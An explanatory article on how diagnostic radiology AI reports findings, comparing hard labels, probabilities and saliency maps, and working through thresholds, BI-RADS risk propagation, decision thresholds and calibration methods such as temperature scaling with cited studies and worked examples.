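# Labels, probabilities and saliency maps: how diagnostic AI should report to radiologists

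## What a diagnostic model computes and what the radiologist sees

Diagnostic AI in radiology is software that analyses a medical image and reports whether it shows signs of disease. Most programs address a narrow question, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. The program can give a label, also called a hard classification, which names one class ("pneumothorax: yes") without a probability. It can give a probability for each possible finding. Or it can accompany the probability with a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output. The same model can produce all three from the same calculation, but they differ in how much of that calculation the radiologist sees.

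### What the radiologist decides

Radiologists interpret scans and write reports that other clinicians act on. When they suspect a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, they have to report more than whether it is present. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) asked chest radiologists whether a pneumothorax was present, whether it measured at least 2 cm, and whether it showed features of tension, the dangerous form in which trapped air presses on the heart. The answers help determine whether the patient needs emergency treatment, but a diagnostic model's label gives only the first.

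Radiologists make different decisions in other examinations. When doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, the radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional CT images for dark gaps in bright vessels. When reading a screening mammogram, the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, knowing that most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

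### From pixels to a score

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and an image classifier is a calculation that turns this grid into one number per finding. *CheXNet* (2017) describes an early chest X-ray model that works this way. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) reports that CheXNet's developers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and put the brightness values on a standard scale. The values then pass through a neural network with 121 layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights across its input, multiplies, adds, and passes the sums to the next layer. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later layers respond mostly to larger structures. The last layer produces one value per finding, which can be any positive or negative number.

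The version of CheXNet for 14 chest findings puts each of these values through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the value from the last layer. The result is the score, which always lies between 0 and 1. A z of −0.62 gives a score of 0.35, and a z of 1.10 gives a score of 0.75.

Each finding has its own sigmoid, so the scores need not add up to 1. An X-ray can score 0.35 for pneumothorax and 0.75 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). This suits chest X-rays, which often show several findings at once. The maker of CXRDetectAI, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in July 2026, tested it on 839 X-rays, 73 of which showed both conditions (FDA, 2026).

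When classes are mutually exclusive, such as benign and malignant for a lump, developers use a softmax function instead. It raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so the scores always add up to 1. Softmax would turn the values −0.62 and 1.10 into 0.15 for pneumothorax and 0.85 for effusion. Stronger evidence of fluid would lower the pneumothorax score further, even though a patient can easily have both. Computer scientists call a task multi-class when the classes are mutually exclusive and multi-label when they can coexist. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a review, found both approaches in use. The final output of one multi-label system in the review was a list of yes-or-no values, one per disease.

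CheXNet's developers set the model's weights by training it on 70% of a collection of 112,120 X-rays, adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty. If the image shows the finding, the penalty is −log p, where p is the score; if it does not, the penalty is −log(1 − p). A score of 0.35 therefore gives a penalty of 1.05 when a pneumothorax is present and 0.43 when it is not, while a score of 0.01 on a true pneumothorax gives 4.6. The penalty pushes scores towards behaving like probabilities but does not guarantee that they will. A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the finding occurs in about 35 of every 100 cases that score 0.35.

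### One X-ray, two labels

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.35 for pneumothorax. To turn the score into a label, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software calls the finding positive. The radiologist would see a positive label with a threshold of 0.30 but a negative label with a threshold of 0.40, even though the image and the model are the same.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the effects of the choice. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the software labels positive, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the software labels negative. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is the diagnosis used to establish who has the disease. It can come from a biopsy or, as is common for chest X-rays, a panel of experts. Hillis and colleagues had two radiologists read every X-ray and a third read those they disagreed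 on.

Such a panel can be wrong too. Hillis and colleagues selected 500 X-rays whose original reports described a pneumothorax, but their panel found one in only 435 of the 985 X-rays in the final analysis. The panel, like the model, had only the X-rays. Hillis and colleagues suspected that the original radiologists had found more because they also knew the patients' histories and could consult other scans, such as CT.

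The example uses real figures for Annalise Enterprise, a product from the company whose model Hillis and colleagues tested. The FDA's summary (2025) gives the product's sensitivity and specificity for pneumothorax at five thresholds, three of which appear below. The counts are what those figures would produce in a hypothetical department that takes 20,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them with a pneumothorax.

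| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed pneumothoraces | False alarms | Label for a score of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 29 | 2,242 | Positive |
| 0.30 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 50 | 1,121 | Positive |
| 0.40 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 93 | 627 | Negative |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 avoids 494 false alarms but results in 43 more missed pneumothoraces. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which cannot be determined from the image.

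The same arithmetic shows why a score of 0.35 need not mean a 35% chance of pneumothorax. In the imagined department, the model gives scores between 0.30 and 0.40 to 43 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 494 without one, so about 8% of the X-rays in that band have the condition. If half of all the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, the figure would be about 62%. These figures are rough because the margins of error around the sensitivities at the two thresholds overlap, but the gap between them comes from how common the condition is, since the model is the same in both cases.

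The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Annalise Enterprise reached 0.984 for pneumothorax. A high AUC is not evidence that a displayed probability is right, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank the X-rays. Halving every score would turn a 0.35 into 0.175 but leave the AUC at 0.984.

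Software could also show the example case as "pneumothorax: 35%". The radiologist would then know that the model's output was not close to 0 or 1, which neither version of the label shows. If the software added a saliency map, the screen might also show a coloured patch over the top of the left lung.

The location of the patch can matter a lot. The model that Hillis and colleagues tested had a specificity below 50% on X-rays that showed a chest drain, air under the skin or air in the middle of the chest. All three often accompany a pneumothorax, and the researchers thought the model might be using them to identify one. A patch over the drain instead of the edge of the lung would give the radiologist a reason to doubt the 35%, provided the map reflects what the model computed.

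### What current products display

Commercial products fall roughly into three types, although some combine features of more than one. Detection software marks suspicious regions of the image. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, the mammogram software cmAssist found 80% of invasive lobular cancers and placed 3.9 false marks per mammogram. Diagnostic software rates how suspicious a lesion or a whole examination is. According to *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, the FDA has approved more than five algorithms for interpreting mammograms, chiefly to support the radiologist's decision, and such systems give outputs for the case as a whole. Triage software moves urgent scans up the radiologist's worklist.

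Hillis and colleagues noted in 2022 that every pneumothorax model with FDA clearance was a triage device. Later clearances, such as that of qXR-PTX-PE, which also looks for pleural effusion, are of the same type. These products show the radiologist very little. Annalise Enterprise sends the worklist a notification of a suspected finding, which can raise a scan's priority but never lower it. According to its FDA summary, the product is not meant to direct attention to any part of the image.

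CXRDetectAI tags each examination "critical" or "routine". The "critical" tag can mean pneumothorax, pleural effusion or both. The software leaves the original image unmarked and stores a separate capture of the finding. Both products compute a score, which is needed to calculate an AUC, but the worklist receives the notification or the tag.

One pulmonary embolism product gives the radiologist a label, and a heat map if it detects a clot, but no probability. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed its introduction in a large hospital system. If the software detects a clot, it moves the CT scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert, along with a preview of the key image with a heat map over the suspicious region. If it detects none, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator.

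The software could reorder the queue, but for the median radiologist, 99.7% of its alerts arrived after the radiologist had already opened the scan. In practice, it worked as a check on a reading already under way.

### Earlier marks on mammograms

Radiologists have used machine output on a large scale before. Developers began serious work on computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in the mid-1980s, and the FDA approved the first commercial system in 1998. It marked areas of possible concern, and the radiologist decided whether each mark deserved attention. In 2001 radiologists still used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, then began to pay more for readings with CAD, and use rose steeply, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. By 2010 about 74% of US mammogram readings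 involved CAD.

CAD performed poorly in practice. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 facilities in three states and found that CAD did not improve accuracy and that biopsies rose by 19.7%. A larger analysis covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the centres that adopted CAD, while sensitivity did not change. Another comparison covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and involved 271 radiologists and 323,973 women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

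A group under Matthew Gromet, however, found that CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader with only a small increase in recalls, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported at the time. Results also depend on what CAD is compared with. In Europe two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* describes an English trial with 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. A systematic review of such studies found no difference in sensitivity between those two arrangements, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Most studies of adding CAD to a single reader found higher sensitivity but also more recalls. The large American studies were observational, so centres that bought CAD may have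 differed in other ways from those that did not. Even so, these studies show little sign of the benefit that insurers were paying for.

False marks are the likely explanation. Commercial systems produced between one and two per case, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Since about five in 1,000 screening mammograms come from women with cancer, a radiologist had to dismiss 200 to 400 false marks for every cancer. The marks came without probabilities, which might have separated strong suspicions from weak ones. It is unknown whether probabilities would have helped, because these studies only compared reading with marks to reading without them.

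Before CAD entered clinical use, the software on its own found more cancers than radiologists did in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images. That advantage did not carry over to radiologists working with the software. Evidence about a model is therefore not a substitute for evidence about its use, and three questions need separate answers. Does the output separate patients who have a finding from those who do not? Do radiologists make better decisions when they see it, and does the form in which they see it affect this? Do patients fare better as a result?

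## What is lost when a model reports only its most likely class

A pneumothorax label depends on a threshold that somebody has chosen. When a model distinguishes several classes, software can also produce a label with no explicit threshold by reporting the class with the highest probability. Even if that class really is the most likely one, it can be a poor guide to how much danger the patient is in. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical argument and hypothetical examples. It uses no patient data, so it shows how a label can mislead, but not how often this happens in hospitals or whether patients fare better when radiologists see probabilities.

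A model trained on labels, as CheXNet was, can still produce probabilities, so Humpherys and Jones do not object to this kind of training. The information in those probabilities is lost later, when developers choose between models by counting how often the top class is correct, or when the software reports only that class.

### From an imaging category to a cancer risk

Their imaging example uses the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), with which radiologists sort breast findings into numbered categories. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) links each category to a likelihood of cancer and a recommendation:

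| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Repeat imaging in 6 months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
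| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

In mammography, radiologists assign BI-RADS category 3 only after a diagnostic work-up, so they do not use it for unclear screening results. The choice between 3 and 4A matters a great deal to the patient, because it determines whether she waits for another scan or has a biopsy.

Suppose a model gives an examination a 70% probability of category 3 and a 30% probability of category 4A. Humpherys and Jones call the possible categories states and write q for the probability the model gives each one. Here a state is the category that a reference radiologist would assign after the work-up. Each state also has an outcome risk, r, which in this example is the share of patients in that state who have cancer. Suppose this risk is 1% in category 3 and 6% in category 4A.

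There are two ways to get from the model's output to a cancer risk. Software that keeps only the top label looks up the risk for category 3, which is 1%. The alternative is to multiply each state's probability by its risk and add the results. This gives the propagated risk:

q₃r₃ + q₄ₐr₄ₐ = (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.30 × 0.06) = 0.025, or 2.5%

Among 1,000 such examinations, about 700 would belong in category 3 and include 7 cancers, while about 300 would belong in category 4A and include 18. Most of the cancers therefore come from the less likely category, and the overall risk is 2.5%. This can exceed the 2% ceiling for "probably benign" because the ceiling applies to findings that are in category 3, and these findings have only a 70% chance of being in it.

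The gap also appears at splits other than 70/30. With these risks, the propagated risk equals 0.06 − 0.05q₃, where q₃ is the probability of category 3. Category 3 becomes the top label once q₃ passes 50%, but the propagated risk stays above the category's 2% ceiling until q₃ reaches 80%. Between those two points, the software would report "probably benign" for a patient whose calculated risk is too high for that category.

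Humpherys and Jones do not conclude that the examination belongs in category 4A. A BI-RADS category is a radiologist's assessment of an image, and a risk estimate from another source cannot simply replace it.

A model's probability can realistically be split between neighbouring categories. The system in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) often matched category 4A lesions to category 3 or 4B. Radiologists also disagree considerably about which findings belong in category 3, according to the review *BI-RADS 3*. Some of a model's uncertainty about the category may therefore reflect uncertainty among the people who labelled its training data.

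### Two separate errors

The 1% is wrong for this patient because it is the cancer rate among patients who are actually in category 3. This patient was labelled category 3 by the model, and some patients with that label belong in 4A. Humpherys and Jones define the label risk as the rate of the outcome among patients who receive a given label from the model. A hospital can estimate it by following up those patients.

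Using the label risk corrects this first error, but the label still discards information. Suppose the model labels 1,000 examinations category 3. In 800 of them the probability of category 3 is 95%, and in the other 200 it is 70%. With the same risks as before, the propagated risk is 1.25% in the larger group and 2.5% in the smaller one. The first group would have 10 cancers and the second 5, so the label risk is 1.5%. That is a better figure than 1%, but it is still below the 2% threshold, and a radiologist cannot tell from the label which 200 women are above it.

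Humpherys and Jones show that the two errors add up exactly. If the propagated risk is correct given the model's output, the extra squared error from looking up the top label's risk is:

average variance of the propagated risk within each label + average of (label risk − looked-up risk)²

The first term measures the discarded information, which no system that receives only the label can recover. The second term measures the error from using the wrong risk, which good follow-up data can remove. In the example of 1,000 examinations, the two terms happen to be equal, so follow-up data would remove half the extra error.

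Adding the model's confidence in its top label would not solve the problem, because the danger also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Humpherys and Jones give an example with three states whose risks are 1%, 2% and 90%. Suppose the model reports the first state with 70% confidence. The patient's propagated risk is 1.3% if the remaining 30% belongs to the second state, but 27.7% if it belongs to the third.

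In their chest-pain example, a model gives an emergency patient a 52% probability of gastroesophageal disease, such as acid reflux, and an 18% probability of muscle or bone pain. The other possibilities are acute coronary syndrome, in which too little blood reaches the heart (18%), pulmonary embolism (8%) and aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery (4%). The most likely diagnosis carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, but the propagated risk, which weights the risk of each diagnosis by its probability, is 5.57%. Aortic dissection contributes 2 percentage points of that because the example assumes that half of the patients who have it die or suffer a cardiac arrest. An insurer that paid for a CT scan at a risk of 2% or more would approve the scan if given the propagated risk, but refuse it if given only the risk for the most likely diagnosis.

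Reporting a few classes instead of one helps only if the software also reports how much probability it has left out. If it listed just the two benign diagnoses and rescaled them to total 100%, the calculated risk would fall back to 0.1%. If it kept their combined probability at 70% and stated that the other 30% belonged to conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, the doctor could calculate that the patient's risk was between 3.1% and 15.1%.

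### When the label is good enough

The label and the propagated risk often lead to the same decision, and Humpherys and Jones give a test for when they must. Let c be the top class. The two risks can differ by at most:

B = (1 − q_c) × the largest difference between the risk of c and the risk of any other class

If the looked-up risk differs from the threshold for acting by more than B, both calculations give a risk on the same side of the threshold. In the 70/30 example, B is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points. The looked-up risk of 1% is only 1 point below a threshold of 2%, so the two results could fall on opposite sides, and in this example they do. If the probability of category 3 were 90%, B would be 0.5 points and both results would fall below the threshold.

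By this test, reporting only a label loses little when the model is nearly certain or the competing classes are about equally dangerous, and loses most when a rare, deadly condition competes with a harmless one. In the chest-pain example, B is about 24 percentage points, so the test could guarantee agreement only for thresholds above roughly 24%, far higher than any doctor would use for a risk of death.

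The decisions can still agree when the test is failed, because B is a worst case. A hospital can measure how often they differ by running both calculations on past examinations and counting the cases that fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It needs outcome data only to find out which calculation was right.

### How propagation can be worse than a label

The propagated risk equals the patient's actual risk, given the information the model received, if two conditions hold. First, the model's probabilities must be correct for that patient. This is a demanding requirement, and it can fail when software moves to a clinic with a different mix of cases. Second, the information may change how likely each category is, but not the risk of the outcome for a patient known to be in a given category. Humpherys and Jones call this second condition rigidity, a term from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's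 work on uncertain evidence.

Medical images can easily violate this condition. Suppose a woman's mammogram has features that make cancer unusually unlikely, whichever category the radiologist would choose. Her risk might be 0.2% if the finding is in category 3 and 2% if it is in 4A. With the same 70/30 split, her actual risk is 0.74%. The top label's estimate of 1% is close to that, but the propagated estimate of 2.5% is more than three times her actual risk. The model's category probabilities are correct here, so checking their calibration would not reveal the problem.

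The table of risks can also be wrong, and small errors matter near a threshold. Humpherys and Jones calculate that if each category's risk could be off by 0.5 percentage points, the 2.5% becomes a range from 2.0% to 3.0%, so the risk is no longer certain to exceed the ceiling.

Published rates vary by more than that. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2.5% and 14.2% of category 4A findings on breast MRI were cancer, depending on the study. Replacing the example's 6% with those figures gives propagated risks of about 1.5% and 5.0%. For category 3, *Post-BI-RADS 3 Mammogram Identifies Invasive Cancers* (Diagnostic Imaging) describes a study in which the two-year cumulative cancer yield was 1.86%. Using that instead of 1% raises the propagated risk from 2.5% to about 3.1%, and the model would have to give category 3 a probability of about 97% to bring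 the risk down to 2%.

A propagated risk is therefore not necessarily better than a label risk, even though it uses more of the model's output. Humpherys and Jones recommend testing both against actual outcomes, along with a model trained to predict the outcome directly where possible. In breast imaging, that model would be trained on whether the patient had cancer instead of on the category a radiologist chose, so it would not need a table of risks.

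### Where the threshold comes from

Whether a patient's risk is 1% or 2.5% matters only if the difference changes what happens to her. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors a way to work this out. In the simplest case, a doctor either treats or does not. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when p is above:

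H / (H + B)

The probability of disease at which doctors treat is lower when the treatment has a large benefit and higher when it has a large harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

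Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, used the formula to calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They estimated that 5% of women who had unnecessary surgery would suffer a serious complication. Serious illness or death would affect an estimated 95% of women whose cancer was missed and 15% of those whose cancer was found, so detection has a benefit of 80 percentage points. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which means accepting 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer detected.

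With two classes, reporting only the most likely one amounts to using a 50% threshold, which is right only if a false alarm does exactly as much harm as a correct detection does good. For ADNEX, a 50% threshold gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 90%, compared with 98% and 61% at the 6% threshold. For every 100 women with cancer, the 50% threshold would result in 24 missed cancers instead of 2. It would also avoid false alarms for 29 of every 100 women without cancer, but by Wynants and colleagues' estimates, that benefit does not make up for the additional missed cancers.

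In the BI-RADS example, the top label changes from category 3 to 4A when each has a probability of 50%, at which point the propagated cancer risk is 3.5%. The software would in effect use 3.5% as its biopsy threshold, although nobody would have chosen that number by weighing the harm of biopsies against the harm of missed cancers.

Doctors can often order another test before deciding on treatment, and Pauker and Kassirer's main contribution was to include this option. It produces two thresholds. Below the testing threshold the doctor does nothing, above the test-treatment threshold the doctor treats without testing, and between them the doctor tests and acts on the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to derive both from the accuracy of the test and the value of each outcome. If Se is the test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and T the harm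 it does, they are:

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + T) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

Suppose a further test for ovarian cancer had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and seriously harmed 0.5% of patients. With Wynants and colleagues' values for H and B, the thresholds would be about 1% and 49%. Women with risks of 3% and 30% should both have the test, while a woman with a 60% risk should go straight to surgery. A yes-or-no label has only one threshold, so it cannot sort patients into the three groups that these two thresholds create.

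### Who should set it

A developer who builds a threshold into the software decides how much harm from false alarms is acceptable for each case found. The developer has the test data but usually knows little about the clinic or the patient. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery calls for a higher threshold than an MRI scan, and that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it.

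Experts can also disagree about the level of risk at which to treat the same disease. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a US government task force later raised it. Patients also differ in how they weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a late diagnosis. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the original threshold model did not explicitly account for the decision-maker's values and preferences.

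Leaving the threshold to each radiologist also has a drawback, because two patients with the same image and the same probability could receive different recommendations depending on who was on duty. It would be reasonable for the developer to measure performance at several thresholds and for the hospital to choose among them, with the probability still visible for patients who have reason to choose differently. Wynants and colleagues recommend publishing results for multiple thresholds, and the FDA's summary for Annalise Enterprise, which includes five thresholds for pneumothorax, shows that manufacturers can do so.

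### What survives of the case for labels

Labels are quick to read. Wynants and colleagues prefer continuous risks in many settings, but they accept that emergencies leave little time for deliberation and that risk groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier. Their argument is sound, but only for labels that name an action or a level of risk. "High risk, scan now" takes no longer to read than "gastroesophageal disease". Software could calculate the propagated risk, compare it with an agreed threshold and show only the result. If the calculated risk is correct and the doctor has no other evidence to add, this leads to the same decision as showing every probability.

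Labels also help people act consistently. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) is meant to help radiologists write unambiguous reports and evaluate their performance. A surgeon who reads "4A" knows that the radiologist recommends a biopsy, and the patient can look up the category in the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report*. If reports gave a percentage instead, each reader would have to decide what to do with it.

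This advantage also remains, largely because BI-RADS was designed around risk. Its categories correspond to ranges of cancer risk, and each has a recommendation. A model's predicted category lacks this link to risk unless somebody checks how many patients with each predicted category have cancer.

A label with a fixed threshold has been tested at that threshold, so its sensitivity and specificity are known. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a radiologist who sees "35%" and decides case by case how to interpret it. This is a good reason to keep a threshold, but not to hide the probability, because the software can display both. The measured performance also describes only the software's label, not the decision of a radiologist who can overrule it.

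The label risk is the hardest of these advantages for a supporter of probabilities to dismiss. It is calculated from patient outcomes, so it requires neither a table of category risks nor the rigidity assumption. For example, 1.86% of the women whom radiologists assigned to category 3 were found to have cancer, which supports offering women in that category repeat imaging.

A hospital cannot reuse it for a model's category 3, because that category would contain a different mix of findings. The hospital could instead calculate its own figure by following up the patients its software had labelled. That figure would be correct on average for everyone with the label, but too high for some and too low for others, such as the 200 women in the earlier example, whose risk was 2.5% when the average was 1.5%.

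## When a reported probability can be taken at face value

A propagated risk is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A radiologist can take them at face value only if the model is calibrated, which has to hold for every probability it reports. In symbols, where Y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and p̂ is the reported probability:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p

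*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for models that choose among several classes. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. This condition covers only the top class. Suppose a model reports (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for 100 patients, of whom 70 belong to the first class, 5 to the second and 25 to the third. The first probability is right, but the other two are badly wrong. If the third class is the dangerous one, the risk calculated from these probabilities will be far too low. Humpherys and Jones therefore use a stricter condition, under which each class must occur as often as stated among patients who receive the same full list of probabilities.

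### What calibration leaves open

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. In the benchmark *MVC-Bench* (2026), one model classified diabetic eye disease correctly 68% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

Humpherys and Jones give the extreme example of a predictor that assigns every patient the population prevalence. In the imagined department with 20,000 chest X-rays and 1,000 pneumothoraces, it would report 5% for everyone. Exactly 5% of those patients have a pneumothorax, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, it would label every patient negative and be right 95% of the time. But it is useless because it cannot distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from those without one, which gives it an AUC of 0.5. A predictor can also have a high AUC but wrong probabilities, as in the earlier example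 of the halved scores.

Calibration also does not establish an individual patient's risk. The constant predictor gives every patient 5%, while a better model might give one of them 35%, and both models can be calibrated. Each figure is the rate of disease in a group the patient belongs to, and the better model sorts patients into more informative groups.

### Measuring calibration by hand

Nobody can check a probability against a single outcome, so researchers group cases with similar probabilities and count. The 20 X-rays below are invented.

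| Reported probability | X-rays | With pneumothorax | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the reported probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above the diagonal and the last lies below it. The model is overconfident, because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high.

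The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

(10/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.20) = 0.10

Scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers group them into bins to measure calibration, and the result depends on how they choose the bins. If half the probabilities in a bin are 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low, the errors cancel. When a finding is rare, most scores land in the lowest bin. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) handles this with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside the expected calibration error (ECE) because the Brier score needs no bins.

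The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a pneumothorax is present and 0 if not. A lower score is better. In the first row, the two X-rays with a pneumothorax contribute 0.9² each and the eight without one contribute 0.1² each, for a total of 1.70. The other rows contribute 1.20 and 1.40. The sum is 4.30, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.215.

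In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, showed that this score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the reported and observed rates, here (0.5 × 0.10²) + (0.25 × 0²) + (0.25 × 0.20²) = 0.015. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's observed rate and the overall rate of 35%, here (0.5 × 0.15²) + (0.25 × 0.05²) + (0.25 × 0.25²) = 0.0275. Uncertainty depends only on how common the finding is, and here it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.015 − 0.0275 + 0.2275 = 0.215.

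| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.69 |
| 35% for everyone | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| The model above, corrected to 20%, 40% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.69 |

The constant predictor has a better ECE than the model, but the Brier score correctly ranks the model higher because it rewards resolution, which the constant predictor lacks. *Revisiting Performance Claims* uses the constant predictor as its baseline and reports how much a model improves on it. In this example, the improvement is 5% before the correction and 12% after.

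The two measures also rank models differently on real data. *Multi-sequence magnetic resonance imaging radiomics integrated with clinical features* compared eight models that predicted whether cervical cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The model with the best Brier score, 0.125, had an ECE of 0.110. A simpler model had a worse Brier score of 0.147 but a better ECE of 0.075.

### Temperature scaling

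Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks of 2017 were often overconfident, unlike smaller networks from earlier years. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by raising its confidence. In one experiment, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, works on the value z that the last layer produces before the sigmoid. It has three steps:

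1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training, and run the finished model on them.
2. Divide every z by the same positive number T, the temperature, and apply the sigmoid as usual. Find the T that gives the lowest average penalty, using the same −log p penalty as in training.
3. Keep that T, and divide every future z by it.

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%. With T = 2, the earlier z of 1.10 becomes 0.55, and the probability falls from 75% to 63%. The z of −0.62 becomes −0.31, and its probability rises from 35% to 42%. A temperature below 1 pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Dividing every z by the same number does not change the order of the cases, the AUC or a label based on a 50% threshold.

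Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Guo and colleagues used no medical data, but later work on medical images found similar gains. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group in which temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 85% to 95% on images of cervical cells. All these results depend on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the images used to fit T come from the same source as those the model will later classify.

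### When the images come from another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, examined what happens when that assumption fails. They trained two networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, collected at another hospital. The AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for one network and from 0.935 to 0.810 for the other.

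The first network had an ECE of 0.022 for pneumothorax but 0.181 for pleural effusion, so good calibration for one finding doesn't guarantee good calibration for another. Rarity may explain part of the difference, since a model that gives nearly everyone a low probability of a rare finding will have a low ECE. The labels may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain findings as positive in training but left them out of the test.

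They then fitted temperatures on 202 Stanford X-rays and applied them to the new hospital's images. In all four combinations of network and finding, average confidence on wrong predictions rose, for example from 72% to 76%. This had to happen because all four temperatures were below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat the rise as a safety problem. More importantly, the ECE barely moved in any of the four, so a correction fitted at one hospital did not repair calibration at the other.

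MRI models have shown the same weakness. *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* reports calibration slopes, which measure how quickly the observed log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of disease rise with the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The slopes were close to 1 for the training patients but ranged from 0.13 to 0.84 at a second centre. With a slope of 0.13 and no other error, a reported 90% would correspond to an actual rate of about 57%.

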